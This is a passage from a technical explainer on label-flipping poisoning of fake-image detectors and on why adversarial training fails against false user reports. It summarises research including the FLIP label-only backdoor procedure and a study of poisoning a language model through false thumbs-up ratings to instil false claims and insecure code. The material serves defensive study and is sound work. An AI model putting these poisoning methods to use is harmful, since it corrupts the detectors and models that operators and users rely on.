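How well a generator's images cluster inside a fake-image detector therefore matters, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by flipping their labels. Cao and Gong's detectors missed most fakes from methods they had not been trained on, which suggests that each method's images form a separate group.

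In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 attacks on groups to see what makes a group vulnerable. They defined the groups by human annotations and flipped the labels of existing training examples. On CelebA, one of their three datasets, they trained networks of three sizes to predict gender from photographs of celebrities, and attacked groups defined by traits such as age, hair colour and beards.

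With two false labels per correct one, a group making up 3% of the CelebA training set lost up to about 25 points. A group of the same relative size in a dataset of census-style records lost up to 80 points. Gupta and colleagues think the losses differ because the model can identify some groups more easily than others. The records list the defining features, while a network has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. A generator that leaves a strong, consistent trace in its images might be closer to the case of the census-style records.

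Attacks of the same strength did more damage to larger models. The damage was 22% greater for the largest CelebA network than for the smallest, and the gap was 45% on internet comments. In one group of 314 comments, a very small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. A larger model has more capacity to learn an exception for a small group without changing its other answers, so an operator who moves to a larger model may make this attack easier.

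Very small groups were hard to poison. The smallest in CelebA lost 9 points on average, and the smallest among the comments lost 4, because the models did not apply the false labels to new members of the group. Images from a brand-new generator might be similarly hard to poison while the operator has only a handful of them, but relying on this would be unwise. Gupta and colleagues note that *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, which used support vector machines, found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability.

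### Flips that plant a backdoor

False labels can also teach a classifier to react to a trigger that appears in none of its training images. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and labels them as the class the trigger should produce. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that achieves the same effect by changing only the labels.

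The principle is easier to see in a cruder attack used as a comparison for FLIP. Suppose the trigger is a faint pattern of stripes. Some ordinary photographs already look slightly stripy. If the attacker labels enough of those "deer", the network learns to associate stripes with deer and may then classify a striped truck as a deer. FLIP finds a better and less obvious set of photographs to relabel.

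1. Train several models on data with an ordinary backdoor, trigger included, and record how their weights change during training.
2. Search for labels that would change the weights in nearly the same way when attached to the original, unaltered images.
3. Flip the labels of the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong answer, up to a chosen number.

Jha and colleagues flipped 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, or 2%. The model trained on these labels classified 99.4% of images with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

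Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, they reached 99.7%, almost exactly the original result. With small high-contrast patches, they reached only 32.4% in a single run, where Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The attack works, but its success can depend heavily on the trigger and the setup.

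In its basic form, FLIP requires an attacker who knows the training images and the network the operator will use, and who can relabel any image in the set. Jha and colleagues show that the attack still works with incomplete knowledge of the images, the network and the training settings. Control over the labels is harder to do without, because FLIP selects which labels to flip from the whole training set.

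Someone pressing a feedback button has much less control. In the running example, the reporter cannot change the labels of the million trusted images, and 2% of the training set would be about 20,400 labels, more than all the reports in the round. The published tests also used datasets with ten or more classes, so it is unclear how well FLIP would work on a detector with only two, "real" and "fake".

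A reporter who uploads images can plant a backdoor more easily by putting the trigger in the images. Cao and Gong did this to 5% of their training faces and labelled them "real", and their detector then classified every test face with the trigger as real. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) describes subtler image-altering backdoors for deepfake detectors. FLIP changes only the labels, so controlling the images does not rule out a backdoor. It is a greater concern where the operator picks the images and outsiders only label them, as when a company pays crowd workers to label a public dataset.

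### Why overall accuracy hides chosen flips

Cao and Gong measured the average damage from false labels spread over the whole dataset. Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage in one small part of it, and Jha and colleagues measured it only on images with a trigger. A classifier can do well on the first measure and very badly on the others.

In the running example, 2,000 false labels aimed at the new generator lower the score of its fakes from 1.0 to 0.2. If the same labels were scattered at random over the whole training set, they would lower an obvious fake's score only to about 0.998.

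Overall accuracy can even make the more harmful attack look milder. Take a test set with 5,000 real images and 250 fakes from each of 20 generators. Suppose that random flips lower the detector's accuracy by four points on every kind of image, while chosen flips destroy its ability to recognise one generator and do nothing else. (The detection rates are invented.)

| | No attack | Random flips | Chosen flips |
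|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| True negative rate | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| Fakes caught from the targeted generator | 90% | 86% | 10% |

The random flips lowered overall accuracy by twice as much, but the true positive rate is the same in both cases. Only the last row shows that the detector now misses almost all of one generator's images.

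*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), a paper on recognising vehicles by sound, states a general limit. If an attack harms only one group, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that group's share of the data. Here, the relevant data is the test set. In the table, the targeted generator supplies 2.5% of the test images, so a detector that missed all of them would lose at most 2.5 points of overall accuracy. If the operator assembled the test set before the generator was released, the set contains none of its images and the loss doesn't show up in the accuracy figure.

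Small drops in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Dey and Islam trained on the same poisoned labels three times with different random starting points, and accuracy varied by about 0.35 points around its average. If a generator supplied 0.25% of the test images, its share of the training set in the running example, the detector could miss all of them and the drop in accuracy could still fall within that variation.

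The same problem limits how reassuring Cao and Gong's result is. A four-point fall on their test set is about 7,400 extra errors, roughly the number of fakes from a generation method that supplied 8% of all the fakes. Random flips probably spread those errors widely, but Cao and Gong do not break them down by generation method. Such a breakdown would reveal a group attack but not a FLIP backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

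### False ratings of language models

Language models trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down are open to a related attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. The user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then gives a thumbs up whenever the false one appears.

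Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, was trained on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% came from the attacker. The false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. In multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt, the rate rose to 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

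Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With fake financial headlines, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their share. They suggest that ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the false claim. The trusted images in the running example fail to weaken the attack for the same reason.

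The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. After training on up to 5,000 examples, the model never repeated the false claims about the animal and the headlines, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil. With only 200 malicious examples, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to make it accept a new fact. A fake-image detector always chooses between two fixed answers, so the multiple-choice results are the closer comparison.

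## Why false labels fall outside adversarial training

Adversarial training used to protect a detector against altered images does not guarantee protection against false reports. It varies the training images but treats their labels as correct. It also prepares the detector for attacks made after training, whereas false reports affect the data used to train the next detector.

### The training objective

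Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an imagined attacker has made the worst small change to every training image. For a training set of $n$ images, that is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|d_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + d_i,\, y_i)$$

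- $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ is its label.
- $d_i$ is the change to that image, with one number for each pixel value.
- $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Researchers often measure size by the pixel value that changes most, and 8/255 is a common limit. At that setting, no pixel value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
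- $L$ is the loss, here the cross-entropy described earlier.

Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a large network, so adversarial training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it.
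3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the labels that came with the originals.

Suppose a correctly labelled fake scores 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Steps 2 and 3 might find a change that cuts its score to 0.2 and raises the loss to 1.61. Step 4 then trains the detector to classify the altered image as fake too. If the loss stays low even for the worst change within $\varepsilon$, no change within that limit can make the detector misclassify that image.

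The extra steps make training slower. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), one face detector took about 3.3 hours to train normally and 15 hours with adversarial training.

### Results on fake-image detectors

Small changes to an image can defeat an undefended detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an experiment by Carlini and Farid in which the attacker could not see inside the detector and used a substitute model to design the changes. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fake above a random real image, fell from 0.95 to 0.22. The paper also notes that researchers have proposed many detectors but done relatively little work on how well they resist attack.

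Adversarial training has worked best on faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, the collection that supplied most of Cao and Gong's faces. They attacked the detectors with three methods, allowing changes of up to 9/255. On average, the original detectors misclassified 85.7% of the attacked images. Adversarial training with PGD alone cut this to 20.2%, and training with all three methods cut it to 1.1%. The adversarially trained detectors ranked unaltered fakes above real images about as well as the originals did.

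These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Serrano and colleagues designed the attack images against the original detectors, and an attacker who could study the retrained versions would likely do better. The benefit also disappeared on a second collection of faces that the detectors had not trained on, where the error rate on attacked images was 53.0% before PGD training and 58.4% after.

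Sun and colleagues found a similar split. When they trained a detector on five collections of faces, adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked photographs from one of them, CelebA, from 0% to 99%, and its accuracy on unaltered CelebA photographs stayed at 99.99%. When they trained on just two collections, one of real faces and one of fake ones, neither of them CelebA, the ordinary detector still recognised 94.35% of unaltered CelebA photographs as real, but the adversarially trained one recognised only 1.58%. On a collection of general images, the adversarially trained detector gave the same answer every time.

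Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*. They tried three versions of adversarial training on four detectors and two datasets, each with 720,000 general images. All the original detectors were more than 90% accurate on unaltered images. In 22 of the 24 combinations, adversarial training reduced that accuracy to below 70%, often to about 50%. In the other two, the detectors stayed accurate on unaltered images but got almost every PGD-altered image wrong.

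Zhang and colleagues did not see this collapse when they trained a network to tell dogs from cats. They found that the internal features of the adversarially trained detectors no longer separated real images from fakes. Generators often leave only faint traces in an image, so even the small changes that the training allows may erase them.

An operator can instead build on a network that someone else has already trained adversarially. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) used a hardened version of CLIP, a pretrained network that turns images into feature vectors. Against a strong attacker who could not see inside the detector, two protected detectors had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.76, compared with nearly 0 for unprotected ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar design against an attacker with full access, using PGD,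 and its accuracy was about 3% on one dataset and 11% on the other.

Adversarial training may therefore fail on a given detector even against altered images. If it worked perfectly, false labels would still get into the training data.

### The label stays fixed

The adversarial training objective assumes an attacker who controls only the perturbation $d_i$. Someone who reports a fake as real leaves the image unchanged, so $d_i = 0$, and changes the label $y_i$. Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because it only allows larger changes to the image.

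Mavali and colleagues define an adversarial example using the image's true label, but the training loop uses whatever label the operator has stored. When the two match, training teaches the detector to classify each image and slightly altered copies of it correctly. If a user report has replaced the true label with a false one, the same procedure teaches the detector to misclassify the image and its altered copies.

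Suppose the earlier fake, which scores 0.9, is now labeled "real", giving it a loss of 2.30. The loop searches for a change that raises the loss further, which means making the image look even more fake to the detector. Suppose it finds one that gives a score of 0.97 and a loss of 3.51. The weight update then lowers the altered copy's score, so the false label now affects that copy as well.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that small image changes mainly threaten images near the boundary between two classes, while false labels can also affect images far from it. They report that ordinary adversarial training does not adequately protect against false labels. Their own method, FLORAL, trains on deliberately flipped labels instead.

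### The attacker moves first

A false label cannot affect the detector already in service, which never sees labels, whereas an adversarial example targets exactly that detector.

The adversarial training objective describes the second situation. The minimum over models stands outside the maximum over changes, so the operator commits to a detector and the attacker responds to it. With false reports, the attacker commits to a set of labels and the operator's training responds. Writing this down takes a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

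$$\max_{\tilde y} \; A\big(\hat\theta(\tilde y)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\tilde y) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_i,\, \tilde y_i)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the full list of labels after the attack, and the attacker can make at most $B$ of them false. $\hat\theta(\tilde y)$ is the detector the operator trains on those labels. $A$ measures what the attacker wants, such as the share of one generator's future images that the detector misses. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem of the same form for attackers who alter training images but leave the labels correct.

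An operator who switches to adversarial training changes only the inner problem:

$$\hat\theta(\tilde y) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|d_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + d_i,\, \tilde y_i)$$

The attacker still chooses $\tilde y$ first, and training still fits the detector to it.

The training loop can simulate an attack on a finished detector with little computation, because it has the current weights and can work on each image separately. Simulating a poisoning attack is much harder because, in principle, the operator would have to train a new detector for every set of flips it wanted to consider. The operator also could not judge the flips one at a time, because false labels that don't change the answer individually can change it together, as 501 of them do in the running example.

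The two gaps are separate, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Attacker acts before training | Attacker acts on the finished detector |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly alters images | Adversarial training can help | The case adversarial training targets |
| Changes labels | Adversarial training gives no guarantee | No effect on the detector |

### An example with 60% of labels flipped

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 fakes from a new generator, and attackers have got 600 of them labelled "real". Assume that no other training image affects the detector's scores for these fakes, and that the detector cannot tell the 600 from the other 400 and treats them all alike.

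Under ordinary training, let $s$ be the score that the detector gives these images. The average loss is

$$-0.4\ln s - 0.6\ln(1-s)$$

Its slope, $-0.4/s + 0.6/(1-s)$, is zero at $s = 0.4$. As before, the score equals the share of images labelled "fake", and the detector classifies them all as real.

Under adversarial training, the scores of slightly altered copies matter too. Let $m$ be the lowest score that a change within $\varepsilon$ can produce, and $M$ the highest. For an image labelled "fake", the worst change is the one that gives the score $m$. For an image labelled "real", it is the one that gives $M$. The average loss becomes

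$$-0.4\ln m - 0.6\ln(1-M)$$

Since $M$ is at least as large as $m$, replacing $M$ with $m$ cannot increase this expression, so the adversarial loss is at least $-0.4\ln m - 0.6\ln(1-m)$. This is the ordinary loss with $m$ in place of $s$, and its minimum is 0.673, at $m = 0.4$. The adversarial loss reaches this minimum only if $M$ is also 0.4. The best detector therefore gives a score of 0.4 to each image and to every altered copy within $\varepsilon$ of it.

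The table compares three detectors on these labels.

| Scores for the group | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for the images, between 0.4 and 0.7 for altered copies | 0.673 | 1.089 |
| 0.4 for the images and all altered copies | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 for the images and all altered copies | 1.424 | 1.424 |

Only the third detector correctly classifies the original images as fake, and it has the highest loss under both kinds of training. The first two have equal loss under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, the second has a lower loss than the first, even though it also misclassifies every altered copy and the first correctly classifies some of them as fake.

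The same derivation works for any flip rate $r$. Both kinds of training give a score of $1-r$, so the tipping point stays at 50%.

A large network might instead memorise the labels one by one. Ordinary training would then give each of the 600 mislabelled fakes a score near 0. If the images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that their sets of altered copies don't overlap, adversarial training could also give every altered copy of those fakes a score near 0.

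### A distance that covers both attacks

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, give a formula that puts image changes and label changes on one scale. The cost of turning one labelled image $(x, y)$ into another $(x', y')$ is

$$\|x - x'\| + k \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y']$$

The first term charges for altering the image. The second adds $k$ if the labels differ and nothing if they match.

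One form of the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, compares two datasets of the same size by pairing each item in one with a different item in the other. The distance is the average gap between paired items, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues train a model to minimize its loss on the worst dataset within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the training set.

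If $k$ is infinite, a dataset with even one changed label is infinitely far from the original, so training prepares the model only for altered images. For several common linear classifiers, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. They point out that such methods implicitly assume every label is correct, which is unrealistic in most applications.

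If $k$ is finite, each flip adds $k/n$ to the distance from the correct dataset, so a limit of $\rho$ allows at most $\rho n/k$ flips. In the running example, 2,000 false labels among 1,020,000 put the poisoned dataset at a distance of about $0.002k$ from the correct one. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that image changes are measured by their largest pixel change, and that $k = 1$. Flipping one label then counts as much as turning a black picture white, but all 2,000 flips together move the dataset only about a sixteenth as far as changing every image by 8/255.

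Adversarial training limits each change separately instead of limiting the average. A separate limit on each change cannot describe an attack with only a few false labels, because it lets every label in the dataset flip if $k$ is within the limit and none if $k$ is larger. A limit on the average allows some labels to flip and not others.

### Altered images with correct labels

Adversarial training can protect against one kind of poisoning, in which the attacker slightly alters the training images but leaves every label correct. In the simplest such attack that Tao and colleagues studied, the attacker adds the same faint random pattern to all images of a class. The network learns the pattern instead of the objects and then fails on clean images, which lack it.

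In tests on CIFAR-10, six attacks each altered every training image by up to 8/255. An ordinary network was 95% accurate after training on clean images, but only 9% to 61% accurate after training on altered ones. An adversarially trained network was 83% to 87% accurate after training on altered images, about the same as the 85% it reached with clean ones. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points on clean training sets, but raised it by much more on altered ones. Adding random noise to the images during training helped much less.

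Tao and colleagues also proved why this works. Their distance limits each change separately and gives label changes an infinite cost. The argument is short:

1. The attacker turns a clean image $x$ into $x'$, which differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$, and keeps the label $y$.
2. The clean image is then also within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$.
3. Adversarial training on $x'$ considers the worst image within $\varepsilon$ of it. The loss at that worst image is at least as high as the loss at $x$.
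4. Averaged over the dataset, the ordinary loss on the clean data is never higher than the adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

Lowering the second loss also lowers an upper bound on the first, even if the operator never sees the clean images. The guarantee therefore holds even though the attacker acts before training, provided that the operator's $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the attacker's.

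Once a label changes, step 2 fails. Suppose the operator has the image $x$ with the label "real", and the correct version is the same image with the label "fake". Every altered copy used in training also has the label "real", so the correct version is never among them, however large $\varepsilon$ is. The inequality fails in the group with 60% of its labels flipped. The adversarial loss on the poisoned labels should be an upper bound on the loss on the correct labels, but it is 0.673, while the loss on the correct labels is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.916.

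The result still matters for services where users upload images as well as report on them. Murphy's attack on face detectors used altered images with correct labels. But the proof limits the average loss, so it does not rule out an attack on a single picture like the one Murphy targeted. Tao and colleagues tested general image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the same training might not work at all on some fake-image detectors. Tao and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors worse. In others they cite, it made networks more robust to noisy labels, which their proof does not explain.

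An expert who relabels reported images can correct false labels, but relabeling would not help with the images that Tao and colleagues altered, because those images already had correct labels.

Giving label changes a finite cost would repair the proof on paper. If the operator allows for enough flips, the correctly labelled dataset is among those that training considers, and the worst-case loss is again a ceiling on the true one. But the ceiling may be too high to be useful. Take the group of 1,000 fakes by itself, ignore changes to the images, and suppose that the operator prepares for any share $b$ of the labels to be false. The true share of fakes could then be anywhere between $0.4-b$ and $0.4+b$, within the limits of 0 and 1. The score that minimises the worst-case loss is the possible share closest to one half:

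$$s = \min(0.4 + b,\; 0.5)$$

Preparing for 5% false labels raises the score from 0.40 to 0.45, and preparing for 10% raises it to 0.50. Preparing for the full 60% leaves it at 0.50. The detector becomes less confident that the images are real but never classifies them as fake, because the labels alone don't show which ones are false.

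## Adversarial training tested on flipped labels

Adversarial training carries no guarantee against false labels, and in the most direct test so far, it helped as often as it hurt. Bal and colleagues trained two copies of a small neural network on the same partly false labels, one normally and one adversarially with PGD, and scored both against correct labels. They varied the data, the attack and the flip rate. The adversarially trained copy scored higher in 10 of the 20 combinations with false labels and lower in the other 10.

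### Two networks trained on the same false labels

Most of the tests used Moon, an artificial dataset of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Bal and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on 500 points. To poison the data, they fitted a straight line between the correctly labelled classes, then flipped the labels of the points farthest from it. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

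| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| 5% | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| 15% | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| 20% | 0.787 | 0.853 |
| 25% | 0.647 | 0.655 |

Adversarial training added 6.6 points at a flip rate of 20%, but less than one point at 25%. Those rates differ by 25 labels, and the attacker decides how many to send, so an operator can't count on the gain.

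With 10% of labels flipped, the adversarially trained network peaked at 0.927 partway through training before falling to 0.853, while the ordinary network never exceeded 0.859. An operator who stopped training at the right moment would have kept most of that gain, but finding that moment requires validation images with correct labels. The peaks are also somewhat inflated because they are the highest scores on the test data itself.

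The next table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to final accuracy under several attacks. Alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA are published methods for finding the label flips that most increase a classifier's loss. The digits are handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of small images.

| Data and attack | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, farthest points | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
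| Moon, alfa | +8.3 | +7.9 | −1.3 |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Moon, LFA | +2.4 | −3.1 | +5.8 |
| Digits, most influential points | −3.3 | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| Digits, alfa-tilt | −0.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

The digits are the only images here, and on them adversarial training lowered accuracy at the two smaller flip rates under both attacks.

These tests used weak adversarial training. Bal and colleagues allowed changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Moon's coordinates run from −2.5 to 2.5, so each point could move by only 0.6% of the range. On MNIST, researchers commonly allow changes of 0.3, about ten times as much. Stronger adversarial training might have had a clearer effect, whether good or bad.

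### Correct neighbours can outvote a false label

Adversarial training may help somewhat when false labels are scattered at random. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that a mislabelled image usually sits among many correctly labelled ones. Ordinary training can memorise the false label by fitting a small region around that image. Adversarial training also trains the network to classify altered copies of the neighbours correctly, which leaves less room for such a region.

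They tested this by flipping 20% or 40% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, accuracy on new images rose and then fell as the network memorised the false labels. With adversarial training, it fell much less or not at all. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did about as well as one trained on correct labels, but on CIFAR-10 the false labels still lowered accuracy somewhat.

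In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000 images. About 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 belonged to the randomised images. On these numbers, the adversarially trained network still learned roughly seven out of every eight false labels.

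The benefit also depends on having correctly labelled neighbours. In the running example, 2,000 fakes from the new generator carry the label "real" and 500 carry the label "fake". If the detector represents these images similarly, smoothing favours the majority label, "real", and overrides the correct ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that even on clean data, adversarial training failed to learn unusual but correctly labelled images, because a network cannot easily distinguish a rare image from a mislabelled one. The images in the first honest reports about a new generator could be rare in the same way.

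For the same reason, smoothing probably does not explain the 6.6-point gain on Moon. The points farthest from a line tend to lie near one another, so most of the flipped points had flipped neighbours.

### False labels make a detector easier to fool with altered images

False labels can also make a network easier to fool with small changes to an image, which adversarial training is meant to prevent. When an ordinary network memorises a false label, it misclassifies a region around that image. An attacker can then make a small change to any correctly classified image near the region to push it inside. If the region contains no other natural images, accuracy on unaltered images doesn't fall.

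Sanyal and colleagues observed this on MNIST. As they randomised more of the training labels, error on attacked images rose sharply, while error on unaltered images rose much more slowly. In a simpler version with noisy copies of one "0" and one "1", ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose considerably. When they plotted the network's internal features, most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images.

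An operator who checks a retrained detector only on unaltered images would miss this. False reports could therefore make the detector more vulnerable to a second attack, in which someone uploads slightly altered fakes. No published experiment seems to have tested the two attacks together on a fake-image detector.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that the effect is unavoidable given enough data. Take any classifier that fits all its training labels, a share $\eta$ of which are random flips. Let $N$ be the number of balls needed to cover every possible image, each with a radius of half the change allowed to the attacker. If the number of training images is at least

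$$\frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability $1-\delta$, the attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of all images. The proof shows that with this much data, false labels turn up close to a large share of the images.

For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2, the required amount of data is at least $10^{784}$ images, yet the effect already appears with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also show that the requirement cannot be lowered much for classifiers in general. They conclude that something about how neural networks learn must make the problem worse, perhaps a tendency to spread a memorised label over a wider area than necessary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise traces a large rise in adversarial error to fitting false labels, in a setting where the correct answers are robust.

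The choice of which labels to flip matters less for adversarial error than for damage to one group of images. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random flips cause at least half the adversarial error of the best-placed flips, if the attacker can make changes twice as large to the finished model's inputs and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Honest labelling mistakes appear to do less harm than random flips. A network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, with about 9% of labels wrong, was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random flips at the same rate reduced robustness more. People mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours for a wrong label to affect. A user who deliberately files false reports has no reason to limit them to unusual images.

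### Overfitting during adversarial training

Adversarial training has a weakness called robust overfitting. After enough passes over the data, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. False labels seem to be part of the cause.

A large network has enough capacity to memorise a false label along with all the altered copies of its image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Standard PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES, a variant that also trains on the unaltered images, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the random labels, with and without attacks. PGD training also converged once they mixed in the ordinary loss at the start. When only some of the labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily as more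 labels were randomised.

Adversarial training can itself create false labels. It gives each altered image the original's label, although the alteration may have removed some of the evidence for that label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, calculate that if the original label is right for only 90% of the altered images, at least about 10% of the labels used in training are in effect false. To check that this causes overfitting, they trained an ordinary network on a fixed set of adversarially altered images. It overfitted, while a network trained on images with random noise did not, even when the noise was much larger.

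This may partly explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw in adversarially trained detectors, though they did not test this explanation. Once a small change has erased a generator's traces, an image labeled "fake" no longer looks different from a real one.

*FrameShield* (2025), a paper on spotting unusual events in video, argues that adversarial training amplifies the harm from false labels and can stop a model from converging. The false labels in the paper come from another model's guesses, not from an attacker.

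*NoiLIn* (2021), by contrast, reduced robust overfitting by randomly flipping a new selection of labels in each pass over the data. It also improved adversarial training when the dataset already contained false labels. The results probably differ because each random flip lasts for only one pass, while a user's false report misleads the network in the same way every time.

### Flipping labels inside the training loop

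The same idea of deliberate flips, aimed at the points that matter most, is the basis of FLORAL, the defence that Bal and colleagues propose. It trains a support vector machine, which classifies a new point $x$ by comparing it with the training points:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b\Big)$$

Here the labels $y_j$ are $+1$ or $-1$, $b$ is a constant, and $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical points down to almost 0 for distant ones. Each training point has a weight $\lambda_j$ between 0 and a limit $C$. Points with large weights influence the boundary most, and points with zero weight have no effect on it.

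One round of FLORAL works as follows.

1. Rank the training points by their current weights and take the top $B$.
2. Pick $k$ of these at random and flip their labels. In the experiments, $B$ was twice $k$, so a round on Moon might flip 25 of the top 50 points.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the support vector machine's training objective on the flipped labels.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest set of weights that the method allows. Every weight must lie between 0 and $C$, and the two classes must have equal total weight.

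The next round starts again from the supplied labels and makes new flips, so the flips don't accumulate. Bal and colleagues ran 500 rounds on the Moon dataset.

This discourages the classifier from depending on a few influential points if the supplied labels are correct. If some influential labels are false, step 2 will sometimes flip them back. On the poisoned Moon data, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips.

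However, the method cannot distinguish false labels from true ones, and in the running example it would probably flip the wrong ones. A support vector machine gives the highest weights to training points on the wrong side of its boundary. If 2,000 false labels have trained it to classify the new generator's images as real, the 500 correctly labelled fakes will be on the wrong side and would be at the top of the ranking in step 1.

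### Why not a plain min-max

A more obvious way to adapt adversarial training would be to have the inner step choose which labels to flip instead of how to change images. Training would then look for the classifier with the lowest loss under the worst $k$ flips. Bal and colleagues reject this because the loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to cause errors on new data. An attacker who maximises the loss would flip the points farthest from the boundary. Such flips are easy to spot, and a support vector machine that tolerates some training errors resists them fairly well. Flipping the points that define the boundary does more damage.

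An attacker could instead choose the flips that bring the boundary closest to the data, but choosing 25 points out of 500 this way would mean searching about $10^{42}$ combinations. FLORAL avoids this search by using the weights to pick influential flips in its inner step. Its outer step lowers the training objective, so the two steps do not optimize exactly opposite objectives, whereas in a min-max problem they would.

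Bal and colleagues prove that the weights converge if they start close enough to a stable solution and the steps are small. The proof does not show that the resulting classifier gives correct answers.

Oddly, their main test on Moon flips the farthest points, the kind of attack they describe as easy to distinguish.

### What the flips add

On the Moon dataset with 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL finished at 0.768 and an ordinary support vector machine at 0.717. The gap was wider at 20%, with scores of 0.865 and 0.771, and under one point at 10%. On the digits with 25% flipped, FLORAL reached 0.830 and the support vector machine 0.741.

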